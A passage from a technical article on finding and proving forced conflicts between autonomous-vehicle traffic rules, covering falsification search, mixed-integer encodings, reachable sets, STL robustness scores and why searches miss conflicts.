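| 56–68 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 68–80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With the ordinary rulebook, the sampler concentrates on the shortest gaps, where the clearance rule is impossible to keep. The last column shows a simple remedy, a rulebook that contains only the trade-off formula "if A then B". The sampler then concentrates on gaps of 44 to 56 metres, most of which force a conflict. It also often samples gaps of 56 to 68 metres, even though the car could have stopped there.

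Running different planners in the same scenario gives better evidence than running one planner alone. If one planner keeps rule A but breaks B, and another keeps B but breaks A, then each rule is achievable alone, which is one of the two conditions for a forced conflict. The two intersection runs above do not prove this, because they may have had different starting conditions. To prove it, the engineer has to repeat the exact scenario, including the random draws.

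Changing the priorities of a single planner can have the same effect. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) describes a planner with strictly ranked rules, topped by collision avoidance, the correct carriageway and the speed limit. When another vehicle cuts in, the ego vehicle can keep these three rules either by stopping behind the traffic, which makes it late, or by moving left, which breaks the lane-keeping rule. Arriving on time outranks lane keeping, and the planner changed lane in 14 of 15 variants. If those two priorities were reversed, stopping would be the better choice.

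A planner that always finds the best trajectory would provide much stronger evidence of a conflict. Wongpiromsarn shows that any trajectory that does better than the best one on one rule must do worse on another rule that is not lower in priority. If the rulebook contains only A and B, and the best trajectory keeps A and breaks B, then no trajectory can keep both, because the planner would have chosen it instead. The planners in these tests are not guaranteed to find the best trajectory. Even with a perfect planner, a longer rulebook makes the result harder to interpret. A car might be able to keep both its clearance and its lane by braking harder than a higher-ranked comfort rule allows, in which case A and B do not conflict by themselves.

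## Proving that no manoeuvre satisfies both rules

A search returns scenarios in which a planner broke a rule, or in which an inner search found no ego trajectory that kept both rules. Either result is only a candidate for a forced conflict, because an untried manoeuvre might still satisfy both. Replaying a compliant trajectory is enough to check it, but proving that none exists is much harder. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, describe the same asymmetry in automated planning, where a plan is its own certificate but a certificate that no plan exists can be exponentially long in the size of the task. It therefore makes sense to run quick searches for a compliant trajectory on every candidate, and to attempt a proof only where they find none.

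### Looking for a way out

The simplest attempt is to rerun the scenario with a different planner configuration. In *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Calò, Arcaini and colleagues (2020) call a collision avoidable if some other configuration of the path planner avoids it. They compared searching for a collision and then for a configuration that avoids it with searching for both at once. The combined search found more avoidable collisions, because the two-stage search can settle on a collision too severe for any configuration to avoid.

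In a conflict search, those remaining severe cases are the interesting ones, and the new configuration would have to satisfy both rules, not just avoid a crash. But a planner's settings cover only some of the manoeuvres the car can perform. Suppose the over-cautious planner from the stopped-car example lets the engineer adjust how sharply it swerves, but not when it brakes instead. At a gap of 60 metres, the car crosses the lane boundary under every setting, although it could stop in its lane.

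*A2CoST*, by Wang, Xu and colleagues, searches for a way to avoid a crash without relying on the planner under test. It uses answer-set programming, a form of logic programming in which the user states constraints and a solver finds solutions that meet them. The solver plans collision-free motorway traffic in which the ego vehicle reaches a goal, such as getting ahead of all the other vehicles. The planner under test then takes over the ego vehicle, and an optimiser adjusts the other vehicles' manoeuvres until the ego vehicle crashes. Finally, the tool keeps the other vehicles' behaviour fixed and tries random settings for the manoeuvres the solver planned for the ego vehicle until one avoids the crash.

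The goal excludes hopeless scenes, such as an ego vehicle boxed in on all sides. Engineers looking for conflicts might want some of those scenes, in which case they would have to drop the goal. They would also need a time limit, because the published loop ends only when it finds a remedy and would run forever on a conflict that no manoeuvre can avoid.

Enumerating paths is more systematic. Ghodsi, Hari and colleagues, in *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, calculate where the car could be one time step later, given its maximum steering and acceleration. They cover that region with a grid of points 0.5 metres apart, discard the points that are off the road or cause a collision, and repeat the step from every remaining point. This gives the number of safe paths, how narrow they are, and how much steering and acceleration they take. To check for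 a rule conflict, the program would also discard every point that breaks a rule.

A count of zero does not prove that no manoeuvre works, because the grid may have missed the only one that does. To pass the stopped car, the ego vehicle must move exactly 2.8 metres sideways. A grid that starts at the lane centre has points at 2.5 metres, which is too close to the stopped car, and at 3 metres, which is inside the barrier. At a gap of 48 metres, the program would report that the clearance rule is impossible to keep and discard a real forced conflict.

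Random sampling can also miss a compliant manoeuvre that exists. Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*, ran an ordinary sampling planner on a scene in which the ego vehicle had to give way at an intersection. None of its 270 candidate trajectories was compliant. They gradually increased the number of candidates, and the planner found a compliant one only when it reached 5,508. Anyone who had stopped earlier might have wrongly reported a conflict.

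### Encoding the scenario as a mixed-integer program

A proof has to cover every possible manoeuvre. One way to do this is to write the car's motion and both rules as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. A solver then either finds values that meet every constraint or proves that none exist.

Take the stopped car at 25 m/s and a gap of 48 metres, with time steps of one second. Let x_k be the distance the ego vehicle has travelled after k seconds, v_k its speed and y_k its sideways shift from the lane centre. The main constraints are:

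- Motion: x_(k+1) = x_k + (v_k + v_(k+1)) / 2, with x_0 = 0 and v_0 = 25
- Braking: v_(k+1) ≥ v_k − 6, and speed never falls below zero
- Rule B, stay in the lane: −0.85 ≤ y_k ≤ 0.85
- Rule A, keep 1 metre of clearance: x_k ≤ 47 or y_k ≥ 2.8

The "or" in rule A is not linear. The standard trick is to add a variable z_k that is 0 or 1, and a large constant M:

x_k ≤ 47 + M(1 − z_k)

y_k ≥ 2.8 − M z_k

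If z_k is 1, the first line keeps the car at least 1 metre short of the obstacle. If z_k is 0, the second line requires the car to have moved far enough sideways. In each case, the other line has no effect. *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* uses the same encoding for every minimum and maximum in the robustness of a formula. If M is too small, the program excludes legitimate manoeuvres and could report a false conflict. With M = 10, for example, a car that passes the obstacle correctly would still have to stop within 57 metres.

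Rule B keeps y_k below 2.8, so z_k must be 1 at every step and the car can never travel more than 47 metres. Full braking gives these values:

| Time (s) | Lowest possible speed (m/s) | Shortest possible distance (m) | Limit (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0 | 47 |
| 1 | 19 | 22 | 47 |
| 2 | 13 | 38 | 47 |
| 3 | 7 | 48 | 47 |

At three seconds the car has travelled at least 48 metres, so the program has no solution. The original example did not let the car brake and steer at the same time. The program omits this restriction, so it still allows every manoeuvre the example allowed, and the proof holds for the example too.

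The engineer then solves the program twice more, once with only rule A and once with only rule B. The conflict counts as forced only if both versions have a solution.

### Finding the constraints that clash

When a program has no solution, many solvers can return an irreducible infeasible subset. *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2025) defines this as a set of constraints that cannot all be satisfied together, but can be if any one is removed. For the stopped car, one such subset contains the starting position and speed, the motion and braking constraints for the first three seconds, and rules A and B at the third second. From this subset, the engineer can see which rules conflict, when, and which physical limit is involved.

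A subset that contains both rules does not show that each rule can be kept on its own. At a gap of 35 metres, for example, the car must stop within 34 metres but has travelled at least 38 metres after two seconds, so it cannot keep rule A even without rule B. The solver may still return rules A and B at that moment, together with the braking limits, because a program can have several irreducible subsets and the solver may not return the most informative one first.

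*Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* gives an example that can be checked by hand. Two cars stand 1 metre from the centre of a miniature intersection, on roads that cross at right angles. The other car accelerates at 2 m/s². One rule forbids both cars from being within half a metre of the centre at the same time, and another requires the ego vehicle to accelerate at between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s². After one second, the other car is exactly at the centre. If the ego vehicle obeys the second rule, it has covered between 0.75 and 1.25 metres, so it is within 0.25 metres of the centre and breaks the first rule. It could satisfy the first rule alone by standing still and the second alone by accelerating at 2 m/s², but no manoeuvre satisfies both.

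Realistic scenes produce longer explanations. In a lane change on a busy road, the same method had no solutions left 1.2 seconds into the drive, when a car approaching from behind in the other lane left too little room. The irreducible subsets contained 39 constraints, and finding them took 1.4 of the solver's 2 seconds.

### What happens between the time steps

The program applies the rules only at whole seconds, and it assumes constant braking within each second. This can cause errors in both directions.

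At a gap of 53.3 metres, the real car can just stop in time, since it needs 52.1 metres plus the 1-metre clearance. In the program, its speed falls from 25 to 19, 13, 7 and 1 m/s, and it takes a whole second to lose the last 1 m/s. Stopping then takes 52.5 metres, or 53.5 with the clearance, so the program reports a conflict that does not exist. Rounding to whole seconds adds at most 0.75 metres in this model, so the engineer can loosen the clearance rule by that amount and solve again. At a gap of 48 metres, the program still has no solution with the loosened rule, so that conflict is real.

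The program for rule A alone makes the opposite error. At 48 metres, it returns a sidestep that takes exactly two seconds and satisfies the rule at every whole second. But the ego vehicle draws level with the stopped car after 1.92 seconds, when its clearance is 9 millimetres too small. A quicker sidestep would have satisfied the rule, so the program's verdict that a compliant manoeuvre exists is correct, although the one it returns violates the rule.

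Malik (2026), in *A Geometric Decision Procedure for STL Feasibility and Repair*, found that such errors are common. In one example, a robot moving at 1 m/s has two seconds to reach a goal area and must then stay there for eight. The goal is 7 metres away along one axis, but the robot's speed and acceleration limits allow it to cover only 3.5 in that time. Malik reimplemented the 2016 repair procedure with steps of 0.2 seconds, and it correctly found the task infeasible and proposed a later deadline. The trajectory it returned for the new task satisfied the requirements at every step but left the goal area by 5 millimetres between two steps. In benchmarks with simulated drones, most trajectories from completed mixed-integer runs broke their rules between steps.

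Malik's own procedure converts each time limit into a condition on the starting state, without using time steps. It guarantees compliance in continuous time if the controller meets certain assumptions. The check is very fast but conservative. For the robot, it extended the deadline by 14.6 seconds when 1.75 seconds would have been physically enough. A failed check therefore means only that the procedure could not certify the task. In a conflict search, the procedure could quickly rule out candidate scenarios that have no conflict, but it could not prove a conflict.

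### Reachable sets

Reachability analysis calculates, for each moment, the set of all states that the car can reach while obeying the rules. The exact set usually takes too much computation, so Lin and colleagues calculate an over-approximation, a larger set that is certain to contain it. If the larger set becomes empty, no compliant trajectory exists. If it does not, the check is inconclusive, because the real car may be unable to reach the remaining states.

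If the ego vehicle stays in its lane behind the stopped car, the calculation only needs to track the distance it travels. After one second, it has travelled between 22 and 25 metres. After two seconds, it has travelled between 38 and 50 metres, which rule A restricts to between 38 and 47 for a gap of 48 metres. After three seconds, it has travelled at least 48 metres, so it cannot satisfy rule A.

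At a gap of 53.3 metres, the set never becomes empty because the calculation uses the true stopping distance of 52.1 metres, so the false conflict from the mixed-integer program does not occur. However, some real conflicts remain unproven. If the calculation understates the stopping distance by half a metre to be safe, it proves the conflict only for gaps up to 52.6 metres and leaves those between 52.6 and 53.1 metres undecided.

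Most traffic rules contain an "or", and the car can comply by satisfying either part. Lin and colleagues use a logic solver to choose which parts of the formula to satisfy, then use reachable sets to check whether the car can do so. If it cannot, the solver excludes that combination and tries another. They tested this on a rule that the ego vehicle must stop for three seconds before crossing a stop line, which gave a formula with five alternatives. The first depended on the past, which no manoeuvre can change, but the second, staying behind the line, led to a compliant trajectory.

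If the list of combinations is complete and every combination fails, no compliant trajectory exists. Lin and colleagues shorten the list by replacing "always (A or B)" with "always A, or always B", which excludes manoeuvres in which the car first satisfies one part and then the other. They argue that such switches are rare over short planning periods, and they partly compensate by ignoring the rule for part of the drive.

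The shortcut is unsafe in a proof, however, because it can exclude drives that satisfy the rule. The six-second drive in the background section kept the pedestrian rule because the car was far away at first and slow later. The shorter list would exclude this drive, since the car was neither far away throughout nor slow enough throughout. A valid proof has to allow a switch between the two conditions at every time step, which means keeping track of more sets.

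Lin and colleagues compared their method with a mixed-integer program and a sampling planner on 150 recorded scenarios in which a driver had broken a rule. The table shows how often each method found a compliant trajectory:

| Method | Safe distance and speed limit | Stop line | Right of way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic solver and reachable sets | 98.5% | 98.9% | 75.0% |
| Mixed-integer program | 97.7% | 69.7% | 33.3% |
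| Sampling planner | 98.4% | 67.0% | 32.4% |

The mixed-integer program failed in two thirds of the right-of-way cases because it replaced the area where the two paths cross with a larger polygon, which left no permitted trajectory. Lin and colleagues' method found a compliant trajectory in 75.0% of these cases, so the program missed one in at least 41.7% of them. More than three in five of its "infeasible" results were therefore wrong.

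A proof that two rules conflict needs a model in which forbidden areas are slightly too small and the car's abilities are slightly exaggerated. If no trajectory satisfies both rules in that model, none does in reality. Enlarging forbidden areas makes sense for planning, because it keeps the car further from danger. The engineer also needs this cautious approach to show that each rule is achievable alone.

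### Measuring the size of a conflict

Once engineers have proven a conflict, they will want to know how far they must relax the rules to resolve it. The conflict margin is one measure, but it barely changes across the stopped-car conflict. Engineers can instead find the smallest relaxation that makes the rules compatible. They give each constraint a slack variable, which is the amount by which the car may violate it, and have the solver minimise the total slack.

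For the miniature intersection, *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* reports that shrinking the shared box by 0.26 metres on one side and 0.07 metres on another is enough to repair the rule. The repaired rule holds at the time steps of 1 and 1.2 seconds, but not between them. At 1.05 seconds the other car is 0.10 metres past the centre. The ego vehicle, whatever it does, is between 0.17 metres before the centre and 0.38 metres past it, so both are inside the smaller box. The alternative repair lowers the minimum acceleration from 1.5 to 0.68 m/s², close to the exact limit of 0.67.

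Choosing the smallest total relaxation can lead to a crash. At a gap of 48 metres, driving into the stopped car violates the clearance rule by only 1 metre, while passing it with full clearance takes the ego vehicle 1.95 metres over the lane boundary. Chu and colleagues prevent this by limiting how far each rule may be loosened. Their method can also relax the timing, by shortening the window of an "always" or lengthening that of an "eventually". If no relaxation within the limits is enough, the drone follows one of the two conflicting commands.

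A priority order also prevents the crash from being selected as the best manoeuvre, as long as avoiding collisions ranks highest. Halder and colleagues turn each rule's robustness into a violation score. The usual method minimises the top rule's score, holds it at that value and moves on to the next rule. Applied strictly, this lets a difference of 0.001 in a high-ranking rule's score outweigh a huge difference in a lower one's. Halder and colleagues therefore group the scores into a few levels of severity, which also lets them solve a single optimisation problem instead of one per rule.

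A broken-down vehicle blocking the lane illustrates the levels. The rules, in order of priority, are to avoid collisions, make progress and stay in the lane. The best trajectory passes the vehicle and returns to the lane, with violation scores of 0, 1 and 1 for the three rules. Another stays in the lane but makes little progress, with scores of 0, 5 and 0. Even the best trajectory breaks the progress rule slightly, so an engineer would have to check whether that rule can be satisfied on its own before calling this a forced conflict.

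Halder and colleagues also include the duration of a violation in its cost, because a brief excursion and a long one can reach the same maximum distance over the lane boundary. Their solver samples trajectories and may miss the best one, so its costs are better suited to measuring a conflict that has already been proven than to proving that one exists.

Relaxing the rules is also useful on the road. Wu and Lyu (2026) explain in *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* that a planner treating conflicting rules as hard constraints finds no solution and falls back on conservative behaviour such as freezing, which can increase the danger. Their planner first relaxes the rules as little as possible, then trades off the remaining objectives.

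For the stopped car, the lane rule has to give way by 1.95 metres at every gap in the conflict, so this figure does not distinguish a near miss from a hopeless case. It is more informative to keep both rules and ask what else would have had to be different:

| Gap (m) | Braking needed to keep both rules (m/s²) | Highest starting speed without a conflict (m/s) | How much earlier the car had to brake (s) |
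|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 7.62 | 22.2 | 0.44 |
| 45 | 7.10 | 23.0 | 0.32 |
| 48 | 6.65 | 23.7 | 0.20 |
| 51 | 6.25 | 24.5 | 0.08 |

Each column suggests a different remedy: better brakes, a lower speed or an earlier reaction.

### Choosing the start time

The last column also shows how much the verdict depends on the start time. At 48 metres the conflict is unavoidable, but a fifth of a second earlier the car could still have obeyed both rules. A proof applies only to its starting state, so the engineer should report that state and look for the last moment when a compliant trajectory existed.

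Lin and colleagues define the time-to-comply as the last moment at which a vehicle can still avoid breaking a rule. In their three worked examples, the planned trajectories first broke a rule after 2.6, 3.0 and 1.8 seconds, and the times-to-comply were 2.4, 2.4 and 1.0 seconds. The calculation includes only a few standard manoeuvres, such as full braking, full acceleration and full steering, so the real last chance may have come slightly later.

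An engineer can repeatedly halve the search interval to find the last moment from which a compliant trajectory exists. If one exists from some point in a recorded run, one also exists from every earlier point, because the car could have followed the recording to the later point and complied from there. In a ten-second run, seven checks locate the last such moment to within a tenth of a second.

Almost any outcome can look unavoidable if the scenario starts just before it. Ghodsi and colleagues generated crashes by having a nearby driver steer towards the ego vehicle for a few seconds. An ideal vehicle could have avoided more than 90% of them by acting two seconds before impact. But a real vehicle might not have predicted the collision by then.

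The scenario can reasonably start when the ego vehicle could first have detected the hazard. If a lorry hides a stopped car, for example, the scenario starts when the lorry pulls out and reveals it. If no manoeuvre can satisfy both rules from that moment on, someone has to decide which rule takes priority. If the conflict becomes unavoidable only later, the planner could have avoided it by braking sooner.

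The lane change that failed after 1.2 seconds does not prove that no manoeuvre satisfies both rules, because its controller made a new short-term plan at every step and its earlier actions may have led it into the conflict. The published repair raises the acceleration limit from 1 to 3.5 and the speed limit from 1 to 1.54. Before accepting this repair, an engineer should solve for the whole manoeuvre from the beginning with the original limits.

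### Assumptions that can void a proof

A proof applies only to the modelled car, which is always simpler than the real one. The lane-change controller replaces the car's curved motion with a linear approximation around its current state, which may exclude manoeuvres the real car could perform. The engineer can repeat the proof with a more capable modelled car to see how much the result depends on the model. If the stopped-car example allows braking at 6.5 m/s² instead of 6, the conflict remains for gaps up to 49.1 metres. The verdict at 48 metres therefore holds, but the verdict at 51 metres depends on how hard the car can brake.

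Most of these checks also fix the behaviour of other road users in advance, which can create false conflicts, as with the scripted drivers described earlier. If other road users can instead behave in any way, the ego vehicle's plan must cope with hostile drivers. *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* handles a hostile driver by proposing a plan for the ego vehicle, finding the behaviour that defeats it, and then looking for a plan that copes with every behaviour found so far. If no such plan exists, the method reports that the rules cannot be satisfied.

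Finding that no single plan satisfies both rules for every listed behaviour is weaker than finding a forced conflict, which requires one behaviour for which no plan satisfies both rules. If an oncoming car may swerve left or right, the ego vehicle may have a plan that satisfies both rules in each case, but no single plan that does so in both cases. The engineer can test for a forced conflict by solving the program again for each listed behaviour separately.

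A proof of impossibility that assumes perfect perception also holds for a real car, because a real car knows less than the modelled one. However, a car may need to know the future to satisfy each rule on its own, in which case engineers learn little about their rules from the conflict. Measurement errors also matter when the scenario comes from a road recording. If the recorded gap is 52.5 metres but could be wrong by a metre, the real gap may have been long enough for the car to stop, so the engineer should repeat the proof with the largest plausible gap.

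Finally, the software may contain mistakes. Wang and Abdulaziz point out that a certificate for an encoded problem applies to the original problem only if the encoding and its implementation are correct. They address this with formal verification in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, which few teams testing traffic rules are likely to attempt. An easier safeguard is to run both the mixed-integer program and the reachability analysis on every reported conflict. If the mixed-integer program finds a trajectory but the reachable set is empty, either the trajectory breaks a rule between time steps or one of the two encodings is wrong.

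## Which conflicts the search misses

Someone will examine every scenario that the search reports, and a proof can remove false conflicts, but neither step reveals a conflict that the search missed. The search may miss a conflict because of the scores, the size of the search space, the planner or the scenario program, and most of these causes leave signs in the log.

### Scores that do not change

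In the lane-obstruction scene from the tests of dynamic rulebooks, Chang, Xu and colleagues score the centreline rule as the negative of the car's largest distance outside its lane. Every run that stays in the lane scores zero, whether the car drove in the middle or right beside the line, so the score cannot guide the optimiser towards a first violation. For another scene, they use a rule whose score is the permitted deviation from the lane centre minus the largest actual deviation. This score falls steadily as the car drifts from the centre.

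The lane rule in the stopped-car example is graded too, but the conflict margin is still flat over much of the range. The lane leaves only 0.85 metres on either side, which caps the lane score, and therefore the margin, at 0.85. At 25 m/s, the margin is +0.85 at every gap from 54 to 80 metres, so the search has no slope to follow towards the conflict that begins at 53 metres. The engineer can restore the slope by making the inner search maximise the clearance score over trajectories that stay in the lane, instead of maximising the smaller of the two scores. The result is 26.9 metres at a gap of 80, 6.9 at 60 and zero at 53.1, and it is negative in the same scenarios as the margin.

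A score can also stop changing after a violation. In ScenicRules, Chang and colleagues measure how much of the car's area lies outside the drivable area. Once a 4.5 by 1.8 metre car has left the road completely, this area stays at 8.1 square metres however far the car travels. They added the square of the distance to the road, which gives a score of 9.1 at 1 metre and 108.1 at 10 metres. The added term helps only once the car is off the road. The benchmark's collision score is also zero for every near miss, so a conflict search should use the smallest distance instead.

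Two formulas with the same meaning can differ in this respect, as Lidén Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*, point out. One of their examples requires a speed below 50 km/h in third gear or lower, and below 200 km/h otherwise. A program can translate this into STL in two ways:

- (low gear and v < 50) or (high gear and v < 200)
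- (if low gear then v < 50) and (if high gear then v < 200)

If the car is in second gear, one below the threshold, and doing 40 km/h, the first formula has a robustness of 1 and the second a robustness of 10. At 45 km/h, the first is still 1, but the second has fallen to 5. The first formula's robustness doesn't change with speed until the car is within 1 km/h of the limit, so rewriting a rule may be enough to make robustness vary with speed again.

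An engineer can hand-write a score for a quantity that takes only a few values, such as the selected gear, but the score may misdirect the search. Khandait and colleagues report competition results in which ATheNA used only hand-written scores for two gear-changing rules. With freely chosen input formats, ATheNA found a violation of the first-gear rule in five of ten trials, compared with one for random sampling. It never found a violation of the fourth-gear rule, while random sampling found one in three trials.

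A histogram of the scores is usually enough to detect the problem. If hundreds of different scenarios share one value, the search cannot use the score to choose among them.

### Rules that never apply

Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, call a run vacuous if it satisfies an "if A then B" rule only because A never happens, and see no point in counting it as a useful test. To detect vacuous runs, they replace the rule with the statement that A is never true during the period in which it could affect the verdict, and check whether the run satisfies that statement.

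Whether a rule applies can depend on the period it checks. In the six-second drive from the background section, the pedestrian rule checks the distance only during the first four seconds. If the pedestrian stood 10 metres further away, the distance would be 32 metres at the fourth second, 23 at the fifth and 16 at the sixth, so the rule would never apply. A tester who only looked for distances below 25 metres in the log would wrongly count this drive as a test of the rule.

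A conflict between two "if-then" rules usually requires both "if" parts to hold at overlapping times. If each "if" part holds in a tenth of the runs, independently of the other, both hold in only one run in a hundred. A search of 1,000 runs then tests the pair about ten times, so finding no conflict is weak evidence that the rules are compatible. The tester should therefore report how often both rules applied. Checking this takes little computing time, which grows only in proportion to the length of the run, the size of the formula and the number of "if" parts.

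If the count is low, a preliminary search can try to falsify the formula "the two triggers never hold together". Every counterexample is a scenario in which both rules apply, so the conflict search can start from it. *Vacuity aware falsification for MTL request-response specifications* (Dokhanchi, Yaghoubi and colleagues, 2017) similarly accounts for vacuity when falsifying single rules in which a trigger demands a response.

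A drafting error can make a rule hold in every possible run. In a survey by Dokhanchi and colleagues, someone with a background in formal logic had to formalise the requirement that at some time in the first 30 seconds, the speed goes above 100 and stays there for 20 seconds. The answer was:

eventually[0, 30] (if v > 100 then always[0, 20] (v > 100))

No drive can violate this formula. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the "if" part is false at that moment and the formula holds. If the speed is above 100 throughout, it is above 100 for the first 20 seconds, so the formula also holds. The correct formula has "and" in place of "if ... then".

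If a rule is written so that no drive can break it, the search will never report a conflict with another rule, even if the intended rule would conflict. A satisfiability solver can find this error before any simulation by checking whether the rule's negation can be satisfied. Such errors are fairly common. Dokhanchi and colleagues checked 87 formulas that 30 people had produced with a graphical tool. Five were always true or always false, nine contained redundant parts, and another five contained parts that had no effect on the result.

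### Scores that keep only the worst moment

Ordinary robustness depends on a single moment, so it doesn't measure how long something lasted or how close the car came to missing a deadline. Suppose a car must slow to below 1 km/h within five seconds, and its planner always brakes at 4 m/s². From 10 m/s it stops after 2.5 seconds, and from 19 m/s after 4.75 seconds. Both runs have a robustness of +1 because both reach a speed of zero in time. From 21 m/s the car breaks the rule, but the equal scores at 10 and 19 m/s don't show that a higher starting speed brings it closer to a violation.

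Time robustness instead measures the margin in seconds. Akazaki and Hasuo (2015), in *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification*, combine it with the usual margin by averaging. For "eventually" with a five-second window, they take the best value reached by each possible deadline from zero to five seconds and average the results. The car that stops after 2.5 seconds scores about 0.5, and the one that stops after 4.75 seconds scores about 0.05. An optimiser can follow this decline towards scenarios in which the car misses the deadline.

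Positive and negative values can cancel out when they are averaged. In one of Akazaki and Hasuo's examples, an airbag must operate within 10 milliseconds, and the value is −1 before it operates and 1 afterwards. An airbag that operates after 9 milliseconds obeys the rule, but its plain average is −0.8. Akazaki and Hasuo therefore calculate positive and negative robustness separately, so that a positive value still proves that the run obeyed the rule.

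Tests of the method used a prototype based on S-TaLiRo and mostly car models. For some kinds of rule, the averaged version found violations several times faster than the ordinary version, and it sometimes found violations when the ordinary version failed to. Averaging could also help with the gear-changing rules, since it distinguishes a gear that barely stayed engaged for the required time from one that stayed engaged much longer.

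Under additive semantics, both halves of "A and B" contribute to the score, instead of only the worse one. When scores are added over time, a car that is 0.5 metres too close for a single reading scores better than one that is 0.4 metres too close for a hundred readings. The worst-moment score ranks them the other way round. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues compared additive and ordinary semantics on several benchmark models and found that the better choice depends on both the model and the rule. A tester whose search finds nothing should therefore repeat it with the other semantics before drawing conclusions.

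### Three rules that conflict although every pair is compatible

A search that checks the rules two at a time can miss a conflict among three. For example, add a third rule to the stopped-car scene: the ego vehicle may not brake harder than 4 m/s², perhaps because a lorry is following closely. At 25 m/s, the gaps required are:

| Rules to keep | Manoeuvre | Gap required |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance and lane | Brake at 6 m/s² and stop | 53.1 m |
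| Clearance and gentle braking | Swerve at constant speed | 41.8 m |
| Lane and gentle braking | Stay in the lane and hit the stopped car | Any |
| All three | Brake at 4 m/s² and stop | 79.1 m |

At gaps between 53.1 and 79.1 metres, the car can keep any two of the rules but not all three. A pairwise search finds no conflict in this range, although it is 26 metres wide, more than twice as wide as the range where clearance and lane keeping conflict. The log does contain a sign of the conflict, because different planners break different rules at these gaps and none of them keeps all three.

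Checking every group of three is possible but slow. The 19 rules in ScenicRules form 171 pairs and 969 groups of three, and a conflict may involve four rules or more. Running one inner search for a trajectory that keeps all 19 rules takes less work. If none exists, the engineer can remove rules one at a time, as with an unsatisfiable core, and put back any rule whose removal makes a compliant trajectory possible. After at most 19 steps, the remaining rules form a conflict in which every rule is necessary. If only one rule remains, no manoeuvre could have kept it in that scenario, so this is not a conflict between rules. The engineer then repeats the procedure without that rule, because the scenario may contain a second problem.

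### Discrete choices that make the score jump

In many scenarios, the planner must choose between distinct options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. If it passes on the side with more room, moving the obstacle by a centimetre can switch the side and change every score. An optimiser that has only tried obstacles slightly to the right of the lane centre has no information about how the planner passes on the other side.

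The conflict margin does not jump when the ego vehicle's best option switches from one side of an obstacle to the other, because the margin uses the best trajectory across both sides, and the two sides score the same at the switch. But the inner search has to try both sides, because gradual changes to a trajectory on one side can't reach the other without going through the obstacle. If the search tries only the left side, it may report a conflict that a pass on the right would have avoided. It may also discard a real conflict because it wrongly finds that the clearance rule is not achievable alone.

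Choices by other road users still make the margin jump. Suppose an oncoming driver turns across the ego vehicle's path only if the gap between them is at least 4 seconds, and the ego vehicle can obey both its clearance and braking rules only if the gap is at least 4.3 seconds. The rules then conflict at gaps from 4.0 up to 4.3 seconds. As the gap shrinks from 10 seconds, the margin falls towards the conflict. If the optimiser then steps from 4.5 to 3.9 seconds, the other driver waits, the margin is high again, and the search may turn back without testing a gap in the conflict range.

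To detect such jumps, the tester can rerun the lowest-scoring scenarios with slightly different parameters and compare the manoeuvres as well as the scores. If there are only a few options, it is best to run a separate search for each combination, so three choices with two options each require eight searches.

The Part-X optimiser in Ψ-TaLiRo splits the search space into boxes and fits a separate statistical model to each. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, chose separate models partly because a single model has difficulty with jumps. The evidence that this helps is mixed. In the 2026 competition, with freely chosen input formats, Part-X succeeded in none of ten trials on the first-gear rule and three of ten on the fourth-gear rule, while random sampling succeeded in one and three. With the fixed format, both methods succeeded in every trial on both rules.

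### Narrow regions in many dimensions

Even a perfect score does not help if no sample lands near the conflict. Suppose a conflict requires each of d parameters to lie within a particular fifth of its range. It then covers 0.2^d of the search space. If p is this share, the chance that n random runs include at least one conflict is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Parameters that matter | Share of the search space | Chance of a hit in 30 runs | Chance of a hit in 1,000 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
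|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 99.9% | Almost 100% | 14 |
| 2 | 4% | 71% | Almost 100% | 74 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 21% | 99.97% | 373 |
| 4 | 0.16% | 5% | 80% | 1,871 |
| 5 | 0.032% | 1% | 27% | About 9,400 |
| 6 | 0.0064% | 0.2% | 6% | About 46,800 |

The 30-run column matches the length of the ScenicRules tests. Each run in those tests took 20 seconds. At that speed, a single simulator would need 11 days to have a 95% chance of finding a conflict that depends on six parameters.

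Parameters that do not affect the conflict do not change these figures for random sampling, but make the search harder for most optimisers. The engineer can hold such parameters constant after a small trial, and can sometimes combine two parameters that do affect the conflict into one, as with speed and gap in the stopped-car example.

Guided search can find such regions, as it did on AT1. Another competition rule, CC4, requires the last two of five cars in a row to repeatedly stay at least 8 apart for five seconds. Random sampling found no violation in 15,000 runs. CRLFal, the reinforcement learning tool, found one in eight of ten trials, after an average of 44 simulations. But ARIsTEO, which searches with a surrogate model, also found none, so a failed guided search is also weak evidence that no violation exists.

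One test for narrow regions is to run the search several times with different random seeds. If every run finds the same conflicts, the search has probably covered the larger regions, but if each run finds a different one, the search has probably missed many more.

### How the planner affects what the search finds

In the stopped-car example, the scenario parameters put the ego vehicle directly into the conflict, but in a longer scenario the planner's driving determines whether the ego vehicle reaches one. Suppose the ego vehicle is following a 12-metre lorry at 25 m/s, and the lorry leaves the lane 15 metres before the stopped car. When the stopped car comes into view, the gap to it is 27 metres plus the ego vehicle's following distance. A planner that follows two seconds behind the lorry has a gap of 77 metres and can stop easily. The rules conflict only if the ego vehicle was following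 between 0.59 and 1.04 seconds behind.

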